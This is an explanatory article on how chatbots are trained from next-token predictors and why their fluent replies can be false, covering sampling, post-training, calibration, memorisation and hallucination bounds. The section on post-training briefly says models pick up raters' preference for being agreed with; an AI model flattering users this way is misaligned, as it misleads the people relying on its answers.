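# How chatbots imitate human text, and why their fluent replies can be ungrounded

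## How a chatbot is made from a text predictor

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models. A large language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers train it in two stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict a very large body of text, much of which people wrote for other people to read. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

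The first stage explains much of how chatbots sound. Their replies resemble what people write in similar situations, but such a reply can still be false or have little to do with the person who receives it. Some recorded replies to people in mental distress were harmful. It is hard to determine how much of that harm comes from imitation, and the answer depends on details of how these systems work.

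### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sentence "the cat sat on the mat", an example from Schüle's *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2024), has six tokens if each word counts as one. Real systems divide text more finely, so a common word may be one token and a rare word several. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a fully documented family of models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the larger models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The smallest model has 64,256 and needs more tokens for the same text.

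Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "the cat sat on the", it might give "mat" 40%, "floor" 15% and "sofa" 10%, with the remaining 35% shared among all the other tokens (the figures are invented). Multiplying the probabilities of each successive token gives the probability of a whole passage: P(the cat sat) = P(the) × P(cat | the) × P(sat | the cat), where the bar means "given".

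For decades engineers estimated these probabilities by counting how often one word followed others in a collection of text. But a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^50 possible sequences of ten words, far more than any collection of text could contain, and the older models typically looked back only about three words. A neural network, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, instead learns a function that gives probabilities even for sequences that never occurred in training. This allows a chatbot to reply fluently to a message nobody has sent before.

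The software writes by sampling: it draws one token at random, in proportion to the probabilities (often after an adjustment that favours the likelier ones), adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different replies. The text the model conditions on is called its context, and it includes the model's own earlier output. A wrong word drawn early therefore stays in the context, and whatever comes next has to be probable given that word. Schüle reports the criticism that errors accumulate in this way and may be one cause of hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that models produce. Early models could handle a context of about 512 tokens; the later training of *K2-Horizon* extends it to about half a million.

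Nearly all current chatbots compute the probabilities with a transformer, a type of neural network. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers (61 in the largest K2-Horizon model). In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's list with information from the tokens before it, weighted by relevance. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", in which attention lets the network connect "it" with "class". After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token, which can still be affected by a remark thousands of tokens back.

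### Pretraining and the base model

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a real document, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the model would give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in the document. The process repeats over trillions of tokens.

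*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step of this process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models' pretraining text contained 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Web pages made up 76.1% of it, academic documents 13.6%, computer code 6.9%, and Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks 0.04%. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents and removed spam, adult sites, non-English text and many duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. They then gave extra weight to science and technology and repeated the pages that an automatic classifier rated highest, up to seven times.

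Chatbots no longer learn only from text that people wrote. About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in the corpus behind *K2-Horizon* are synthetic, meaning that other models produced them. In a later phase of Olmo 3's training, 5.9 billion tokens came from Reddit discussions that an OpenAI model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions. A new model therefore learns partly from people and partly from earlier models that had learned from people.

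This stage produces a base model, which Millière and Buckner call a "completion engine". It continues any text, including a question. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) gives a well-known example. When the base model GPT-3 was given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it wrote similar requests to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang. This is a reasonable continuation, because the original request could easily appear in a list of exercises, where the next line would be another exercise.

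In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted a much stronger base model, Llama 3.1 405B, with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. A post-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

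Base models can continue a forum thread just as readily. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), researchers gave a base model only a Reddit thread's title, its posts and, on the last line, the next commenter's name. The model then wrote that person's comment.

### Making a predictor answer

A base model will work as a rough chatbot with no further training, provided that the text it continues looks like a conversation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe the traditional method. The developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, sometimes after a few sample conversations (one early version used fourteen), and the model continues from the assistant's label. In this invented transcript the part that the model writes is in bold:

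> The following is a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant. User: My basil keeps wilting. What am I doing wrong? Assistant: **Wilting usually means too little water or too much. Push a finger into the soil, and if it is dry below the surface, water the plant.**

The software and the user supply all the text in ordinary type, including the final label. The model adds the bold text because, in documents of this kind, a helpful answer tends to follow a question and the word "Assistant". The advice is what people write about wilting plants. Nothing in the process inspected the basil, so the advice may or may not suit it.

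Whether the model writes the user's lines or the assistant's depends only on the label at the end of the transcript. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* also used transcripts that ended on the user's label, and the base models then wrote the human's next message. If the model in the basil example kept running, it might write a thank-you from the user. A base model has no token that marks the end of its turn, as *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) points out, so the software around it has to cut the text off.

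Current chatbots keep this layout but replace the plain labels with special marker tokens. Lambert describes the usual three roles: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. The text given to the model ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes until it produces the marker that closes it. When the user sends another message, the new context contains the whole conversation, including the model's own replies, and the model continues from there.

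Models have to learn the markers. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. Ettinger and colleagues had the opposite problem when they tried using dialogues with markers in a late phase of base training. The model began to produce the markers constantly, and its score on a school mathematics test fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer pick out the answers. The score was 46 when they used ordinary words instead of the markers.

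Once a model has learned the chat format, the format affects more than the timing of its replies. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) gave eight small open models that had gone through post-training ten prompts inviting them to describe themselves, and ran each prompt ten times per model. With the chat format, 53% of the replies contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI" and 1% contained talk of feelings or experiences. With the same weights but no chat format, disclaimers fell to 36% and talk of feelings or experiences rose to 15%. An automated judge scored the replies, and the largest model had only 9 billion parameters (weights), so the figures may not carry over to the big commercial systems. Still, the format changed the replies so much that it is hard to treat a chatbot's remarks about itself as plain reports.

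### Post-training

Developers also train the model to behave as an assistant, rather than relying on formatting alone. Lambert divides this post-training into three methods, which many recipes apply in sequence, starting with example dialogues. The model still learns to predict the next token, but only the assistant's tokens count towards the training signal. It is still imitating text, though a much narrower body of it. In an exercise in Lambert's book, a model of about a billion parameters at first rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it gives concise answers and stops. Full-scale recipes use far more material. An experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) that followed the Olmo 3 recipe used 2.1 million example responses.

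Next, people, or other models acting as judges, compare two replies to the same prompt. In the classic version, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which reply the raters would prefer, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring replies. The *Alignment Pretraining* experiment instead trained directly on 150,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a reward model. In both methods, the training signal is how one whole reply compares with another, so the model is no longer learning to predict existing text. It also picks up the raters' preferences, including a preference for being agreed with.

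The newest method uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and code. The model makes many attempts, the program scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Training by reward is called reinforcement learning. *K2-Horizon* used it to train five specialist versions of its largest model on work such as web search and scientific reasoning, then merged them into one model. For replies that a program can't check, such as a message of comfort, developers depend mostly on examples and ratings.

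The stages of training are now less separate than this account suggests. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction examples and written-out reasoning in the last part of base training to prepare the model for later stages. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* tested eight base models and found that two could already write correctly formatted requests to outside software, a skill one would expect only from a finished assistant. A recent base model may therefore not be a pure sample of how people write.

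### The model and the product

The chatbot that a person uses on a website or a phone is a product, and the model is one part of it. Most products open the context with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally does not see. It may give the date, set a tone or correct a recurring fault; Lambert's example tells the chatbot to answer in the style of a pirate. A search function adds passages from web pages to the context, and a memory function adds notes from earlier conversations. These additions change the text that the model continues, which can change the reply completely even though the weights stay the same.

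Safety filters are separate programs that examine the user's messages or the model's replies, and they can block a reply or replace it with a standard notice. In 2022, OpenAI acknowledged that the safety of such a system depends on how a company deploys the model as well as on the model itself, and promised content filters and monitoring for misuse.

Two products built on one model can therefore treat the same user quite differently, and a transcript of a harmful reply is incomplete evidence about the model. The fault may lie in the weights, but a hidden instruction, a note saved from an earlier conversation or a filter that failed to act could also have contributed, and the transcript alone rarely shows which.

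### How much of the predictor remains

Pretraining still takes most of the computation where developers publish figures. For Olmo 3, base training used over 90% of it. OpenAI said in 2022 that its post-training used less than 2% as much computation and data as pretraining, and described it as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. Schüle takes a similar view of meaning, arguing that post-training steers the output but leaves the model's internal representation of language largely unchanged. If that is right, a chatbot is still basically a predictor of human text, steered toward polite replies.

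Post-training's share of the computation has been growing at the leading companies. By Lambert's count, it was about 5% for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that made training on checkable tasks famous. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a massive shift from ever-larger pretraining to adding reinforcement learning after it. Lambert broadly accepts that post-training draws out what the base model already contains, but he expects this to hold only for lighter post-training.

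Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model does nothing but predict tokens because it learned by predicting them. The inference ignores post-training. It also confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does, since a model may learn translation or arithmetic as a way to predict better. Their objection is sound and rebuts the argument that a predictor cannot reason or understand, but it doesn't show that the model learned to care about the truth or the user. For most of its training, the model's weights were adjusted to make human text more predictable. This favored true statements only to the extent that people write them, and the eventual user played no part in it because their messages did not yet exist.

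## What it means to match the distribution of human text

Researchers often describe a base model as matching the distribution of human text. This means that if 30% of the people who write a certain opening continue it with a certain word, the model gives that word a 30% probability after that opening, and the same holds for every other opening and word. A model can do this without being able to recite any document, and the statements it gives a high probability may be false.

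Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, separates three distributions that many accounts confuse. The first is the distribution of everything people write in a language, which nobody can observe in full. The second is the training distribution, which consists of the frequencies in the corpus that developers collect as a sample of that writing. The third consists of the model's own probabilities. Training moves these probabilities toward those of the corpus. How well they then fit human writing in general depends on whether the corpus is representative and how the model handles text missing from it.

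### The loss that training lowers

The formula for "the cat sat" extends to a text of any length, with tokens w₁ to wₜ:

> P(w₁ … wₜ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

This is the chain rule, which holds for every distribution over texts, so working one token at a time does not restrict what a model can express. It is also the only practical way to write such a distribution down. Aboulalaâ points out that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens. But a hundred lists of 50,000 probabilities are enough to calculate the probability of any one of them.

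The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text somebody wrote. Because logarithms turn products into sums, each token adds its own term. Suppose a reply reads "You matter", and the model gave "You" a probability of 20% and then "matter" 5%. The whole reply has a probability of 1%, and its loss is 1.61 + 3.00 = 4.61 nats. The nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. A token to which the model gave a probability of 100% adds nothing to the loss, and the loss grows without limit as the probability of the actual token approaches zero.

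The average of this loss over the data is the cross-entropy. Write p(x) for the share of continuation x in the data and q(x) for the model's probability. Then

> cross-entropy = −Σ p(x) ln q(x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first part, H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), is the entropy of the data. Even a perfect predictor has this much loss, because writers continue the same text in different ways. The second part, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)], is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the data to the model, the extra loss from having the wrong probabilities. The entropy depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by lowering the divergence.

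The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. This follows from the inequality ln y ≤ y − 1, where the two sides are equal only at y = 1. If we replace y with q(x)/p(x) and average over the data, the left side becomes the negative of the divergence, and the right side is at most 1 − 1 = 0 because each set of probabilities sums to 1. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the data's frequencies exactly.

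### A forum post and its replies

On an invented forum, 70% of the replies to one distressed post are kind, 20% are jokes and 10% are hostile. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat each type of reply as a single token. The table gives the loss of four possible models.

| Model | Kind | Joking | Hostile | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the forum | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.10 |
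| Kinder than the forum | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.40 |
| Almost never hostile | 80% | 20% | one in a million | 1.86 |

The copy's loss is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.80. This equals the entropy of the data, so the copy's divergence is zero. The kinder model has a lower loss on kind replies, 0.02 instead of 0.36, but its loss on each joke or hostile reply is 4.61. Its average loss is about 1.40, of which 0.59 is divergence. Further pretraining on this forum would change the kinder model until a tenth of its replies were hostile.

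The model in the last row, which practically rules out hostility, has the highest loss, and one that gave hostile replies a probability of exactly zero would have an infinite loss. Statisticians call this property mass-covering, because the model has to give some probability to everything that occurs in the data. Giving probability to text that never occurs there raises the loss much less. If the copy moved 3% of its probability to gibberish that nobody on the forum writes, its loss would rise by only 0.03.

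The loss does not measure truth, kindness or what happens to the person who wrote the post, so the result would still be 0.80 if the three categories were three spellings of a word. With this loss, only the data can make the model's replies kind. If moderators had deleted the hostile replies before a developer collected the page, the remaining shares would be about 78% and 22%, and the model with the lowest loss would never produce a hostile reply. Developers do select their text, as the Olmo 3 team did when it removed spam and adult sites, so the training distribution reflects some of their choices. It also contains only what people posted, so a model cannot learn from a reader who telephoned the writer instead of replying.

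### Temperature

The software that samples from a model can change the shares without any further training. It does so with a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

> new q(x) = q(x)^(1/T) / Σ q(y)^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the copy's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.54, gives about 91% kind, 7% joking and 2% hostile. A temperature of 2 gives about 52%, 28% and 20%.

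The lower temperature makes the model look kinder only because most replies were already kind. Lowering the temperature makes common types of reply more common, so on a forum where 70% of replies were hostile, the same setting would produce hostile replies 91% of the time.

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens. They need to because training only lightly penalizes a model for giving implausible tokens a little probability, and these small probabilities add up over a long reply. If each draw has a 3% chance of an implausible token, a reply of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it has to continue from the mistake. A common remedy, top-p sampling, keeps only the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold. According to Aboulalaâ, the Chinese company DeepSeek reports a temperature of 0.6 and a threshold of 95%, whereas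 the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not disclose the settings of their chat products. With DeepSeek's settings, the temperature would first change the forum shares to 86%, 11% and 3%. The first two add up to 97%, which is above the threshold, so the hostile type would disappear. In a real model the cut is less clean, because the software removes single tokens rather than whole replies, and a hostile reply may begin with the same words as a kind one.

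### Calibration on tokens and on truth

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. Cross-entropy training pushes a language model toward similar calibration, because correcting probabilities that are consistently too high or too low reduces the loss. But the model's probabilities are for the next token, and Aboulalaâ argues that calibration on tokens entails nothing about whether the finished sentence is true. Suppose that 60% of forum replies to a medical question repeat a myth. A model that repeats the myth 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated on the forum's text, but 60% of its answers are false.

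Even so, base models are often well calibrated on facts. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 experiments on mathematics problems and trivia questions. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped the answers that had the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. When base models answered directly, their confidence nearly always matched their accuracy. For example, when the largest group held 70% of the answers, it was correct about 70% of the time. This was true even of models with a billion weights or fewer.

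Their explanation is based on the training loss. If a model put 70% on one answer in cases where that answer was right only 60% of the time, it could lower the loss by shifting some probability away from every wording of that answer, and training tends to find such easy improvements. But the model can make this adjustment only if information about its likely answer is available before it writes the first word. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, they were no longer well calibrated on the mathematics problems.

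These results don't contradict Aboulalaâ. In the experiments, each prompt opened with five worked questions and answers, and the correct answer counted as the right continuation. Where people mostly write correct answers, likely text and true text coincide, so a model calibrated on one is calibrated on the other. After the post with the medical myth, likely text and true text differ.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make the general point more strongly in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that text generation optimises for fit to a distribution, not for correctness, so true statements appear only where the probabilities happen to match the facts or where an outside mechanism corrects them. This accurately describes the pretraining objective. But Nakkiran and colleagues found that the probabilities tracked the facts quite closely on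 trivia and school mathematics, so "happen to" understates the match there. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also conclude that language models form no beliefs or models of the world, which does not follow from the objective alone.

### How close base models come

If a model matched the distribution of human text, it would give human text about the same average probability as its own output, because both would be draws from the same distribution. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* applied this test to seven base models and their post-trained versions, using conversations that included Reddit threads, chats between people and AI systems, and task-oriented dialogues. The base models gave human text and their own output nearly equal average probabilities. The post-trained versions gave their own output very high probabilities and human text much lower ones.

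Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, made a similar comparison on web pages. For three of the four models they tested, the loss on real text closely matched the loss implied by the model's own probabilities, at least when the context was long. The fourth, Qwen3 8B, was overconfident, since its loss on real text was higher than its probabilities implied.

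This agreement is necessary for a match but doesn't prove one. In the forum example, the model with equal shares passes the test, with a loss of 1.10 on both the human replies and its own, even though its shares are wrong. The copy has a lower total loss. For English as a whole, nobody knows how low the loss could go, because the entropy of the language is unknown and each model's loss gives only an upper bound on it. Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss per character was still falling when the context reached about 10,000 characters. Nobody can therefore directly measure how far a model remains from human writing.

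### From word counts to sentences nobody wrote

Predicting text from frequencies is much older than neural networks. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, generated text by hand. He opened a book at random and picked a word, then turned to another page, read on until that word appeared and wrote down the word after it. He repeated this to produce a passage that includes "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". Any two neighbouring words fit together, but the passage as a whole has no subject.

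Shannon's procedure amounts to an n-gram model, which predicts from counts of n-word sequences, here with n = 2. Such a model gives any sequence missing from its corpus a probability of zero, unless its engineers set a small default value. The linguist Noam Chomsky raised a version of this problem in 1957. As Millière and Buckner recount it, a statistical model could rate "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as no closer to English than the same words in reverse order, although only the first is grammatical.

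Neural models avoid the problem by computing probabilities from the context instead of storing a separate count for each one. The network turns the context into a list of a few thousand numbers, and every token in the vocabulary has a list of the same length. To score a token, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. It then converts the scores into probabilities. Contexts with similar continuations receive similar lists. If the corpus holds thousands of replies to people whose dog has died and none to people whose iguana has died, what the model learned from the replies about dogs still shapes its probabilities for a reply about an iguana.

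Experiments on grammar show that this sharing goes beyond swapping one animal for another. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on text in which subject and verb were adjacent. These models still produced the right verb form when many words separated the two. Counting adjacent words could not have produced that result, because the training text had no examples of separated subjects and verbs.

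A model that matched its corpus perfectly would be of little use, since it would give every new sentence a probability of zero and could only recite the corpus. In practice, the network also gives some probability to new text that resembles the corpus. When a base model produces a hostile sentence, the sentence is therefore often new, but in the style of people who wrote similar ones.

### How much the models copy

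Models reproduce some of their training text word for word. However, an exact match does not prove memorisation, because a short or formulaic phrase may simply be predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore count a passage as memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than predictability alone can explain, judged against similar passages the model never saw. They tested the base model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia articles. It completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the passages in its training data and 1.8% of comparable passages from outside it, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation at that length was ordinary predictability.

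Passages of 50 tokens almost never match by chance. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) used that length in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* to measure how often base models copy training text when nobody is trying to make them. They gave three models different kinds of prompt and searched the full training corpora for every output.

| What the model had to continue | Outputs with a copied passage of 50 tokens or more |
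|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence from material close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing at all | 1.9–41.4% |

Olmo 3 has the highest figure, and most of the long passages the researchers inspected in that case were coding exercises and other code. Across the models, the passages copied without a prompt were mostly boilerplate, such as licences and templates, which occurs many times in the corpora. The first row is the closest match to a person writing to a chatbot in ordinary sentences. But the study covers no post-trained models, and post-training could raise or lower the rates.

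A test on European Portuguese supports the same conclusion. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) gave a model the first half of documents it had trained on and had it write the second half. In over 99% of cases, the longest stretch that matched the original was six words or fewer.

Studies disagree on whether model text is more or less original than human text. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that most sequences of five or more words in the output of the models of that time were new. For sequences longer than six words, the models repeated their training data less than human-written text did. But Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, found that human text was more novel than text from Pythia, a later family of models, for sequences longer than four. They also found that larger models produced less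 novel text, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Whether a model's text is more or less novel than human text also depends on the type of writing. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that 52% of the five-part sequences in a base model's solutions to practical puzzles were absent from its training data, compared with 60% in human solutions. For lines of poetry, the figures were 41% for the model and 36% for people.

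All these counts treat a paraphrase as new. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) instead compared texts by meaning, using two families of small models whose training data are public. By this measure, the models drew on their training data over longer stretches than word counts had suggested. But when they continued a human text of 1,000 tokens, one family's output was about as close in meaning to the training data as fresh human writing was, and the other's was slightly closer. New wording is therefore weak evidence of a new idea, both in a chatbot's reply and in much human writing.

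### What post-training changes

The claim that a model matches human text applies to base models. Training on example dialogues keeps the cross-entropy loss but trains the model to match the distribution of those dialogues instead. Training on ratings or checkable tasks drops that loss and raises the probability of replies that score well, however rare they are in human writing. If raters on the invented forum reward kind replies, the model with 98% kind replies becomes the better one, even though its pretraining loss was worse.

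*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tracked this effect through each training stage of OLMo 2. It measured the share of probability that would have to move for the model's answers to match a target distribution. Between the forum copy and the kinder model, that share is 0.28. For OLMo 2, it was 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after training on example dialogues, 0.41 after training on preferred and rejected replies, and 0.44 after training on checkable tasks. More pretraining did not have this effect. Qwen's coding model, pretrained on trillions of extra tokens, scored 0.17, close to its base model's 0.20, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.54. Because the targets were not samples of human writing, the figures show how post-training narrows a model's answers, not how far it moves them from what people write.

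Two other studies compared models with people directly. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared how base and post-trained models continued the same human-written openings, and found that the post-trained continuations shared fewer exact word sequences with a large body of human text. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict people's responses in psychology experiments, such as pressing one key for a real word like "seaplane" and another for an invented one like "bunkpunk". In data covering 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses, post-trained models made worse predictions than their base models in almost every comparison.

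The average differences were small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the type of post-training, but they were growing. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people. Additional training does not have to make a model worse at predicting people, because the effect depends on what the training rewards. Binz and colleagues also evaluated Centaur, a model trained further on human responses from such experiments, and it predicted people better than its base model did on tasks that were not in its training data.

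A post-trained model can still be close to its base model at most points in a text. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared the two token by token on competition mathematics problems, after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. With one training method, the probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions, and with another at more than 98%. These figures may not hold for training on human ratings. Changes at a few positions can still change the reply a lot, because each token becomes part of the context for all the later ones. On the forum, the first few words may determine whether a reply is kind or hostile.

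## Why a model of true text still states falsehoods

Language models state some falsehoods, such as medical myths, because people wrote them. They also state falsehoods that probably nobody ever wrote. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

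Removing every error from the training text would keep a model from learning myths. It would not prevent the invented birthdays.

### Errors learned from people

The best-known test of whether models repeat human errors is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. It has 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of a misconception. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and a popular wrong answer is that you get arthritis. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, which makes sense if they were better at predicting what people write.

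Post-training reduces this type of error. In 2023, Meta reported that the largest version of its Llama 2 model gave truthful and informative answers to 50% of TruthfulQA questions before post-training and 64% after it. Kalai and colleagues also cite several studies in which post-training made models repeat fewer misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Popular myths are fairly easy to reduce because the corpus usually also contains the correction, and training only has to make the correction more likely. TruthfulQA is now of limited use for comparing models because its questions and answers have been online since 2021, so recent models may have trained on them.

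### The bound for error-free text

Kalai and colleagues assume training text that contains no errors, to isolate the other source of falsehood. If a model trained on such text still makes errors, one trained on real text will probably make more.

The analysis covers only plausible strings, such as grammatical statements or documents, and excludes gibberish. Each string belongs either to V, the set of valid strings, or to E, the set of errors, and |V| and |E| are the sizes of these sets. As before, p is the training distribution and q is the model's distribution. The training text is error-free, so E has probability zero under p. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability of E under q.

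The next step is a classification task called "Is it valid?". Half of the test items are valid strings drawn from p, and the other half are errors drawn at random, each equally likely. The task is to tell which is which. Any language model can serve as a classifier here, because it gives every string a probability. The rule is to call a string valid if q gives it more than 1/|E|, and to call it an error otherwise. The share of test items that this rule gets wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Kalai and colleagues prove that

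> err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The first term measures how badly the model separates true statements from false ones. A classifier no better than a coin flip has an err_iiv of 1/2, which makes the term equal to 1. The second term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with dates. It is about 1 for yes-or-no questions, which makes the bound useless for them, and the paper has a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

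The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability of the strings above the threshold under the model and their total probability under the training distribution. It is a weak measure of calibration. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if it were large, rescaling the probability of the whole group would lower the cross-entropy loss.

The proof treats strings above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier's mistakes are the false strings. Each has a 1/(2|E|) chance of being the test item, but the model gives it a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice as much. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the true strings. If δ is small, the model gives all strings below the threshold about as much total probability as the training text does. Little of this can go to true strings, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets no more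 than 1/|E|. The rest must go to false strings.

A simple case shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the strings are statements of people's birthdays, with one true date and 364 false dates for each person, and the model has learned none of the dates. It gives all 365 dates the same probability, which is just below the threshold. The classifier therefore labels every statement an error. It mislabels only the true ones, so err_iiv is 1/2. No statement has a probability above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

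### Why birthdays go wrong and spelling does not

Albert Einstein's birthday appears many times in a real model's training text, whereas an ordinary person's may appear only in an obituary. To estimate how many birthdays are missing from the training text, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. By this method, if a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%.

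Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, then about 20% of the birthdays mentioned in further text of the same kind will be missing from the training text. The model can't work them out, because nothing else about a person determines the date. If it states dates as often as people do, it will get nearly all of that 20% wrong. These errors mainly involve people whose birthdays it never read, since it may have memorized the birthdays that appeared once.

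The full theorem has some correction terms. With s for the share of training facts that appear once and N for the number of training examples, the error rate is, with a probability of at least 99%,

> err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 100 million examples, a share of 20% and perfect calibration, the lower bound on the error rate is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%. A calibrated model can provably keep its error rate to about 20.1% in this case, so the 20% estimate is close to both bounds. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, reports that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the predicted link between hallucinations, facts that appear once and calibration.

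Spelling errors disappear because spelling follows patterns that appear on every page of the corpus. A model trained on thousands of examples of "greetings" gives "greatings" very little probability, even in a sentence it has never seen. In the bound, err_iiv is then close to zero, which allows an error rate of zero. More training text improves spelling in general, but it helps with a birthday only if it mentions that birthday. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the difference with photographs of pets. With enough labelled photographs, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of photographs will teach it to predict a pet's birthday from its face.

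Unlike most people's birthdays, countries' capitals appear over and over in the corpus, so models rarely get them wrong. Models also make errors when there is a pattern to learn. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts, although the correct answer is 1. The model processes tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than letters, which makes counting letters difficult. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got the count right.

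Invented references don't fit the birthday explanation well either. Authors publicize their work, so a paper's title usually appears on several web pages. Yet made-up references are among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This is plausible, but then the share of facts that appear only once in the training data does not explain every important kind of hallucination.

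### Models that never err

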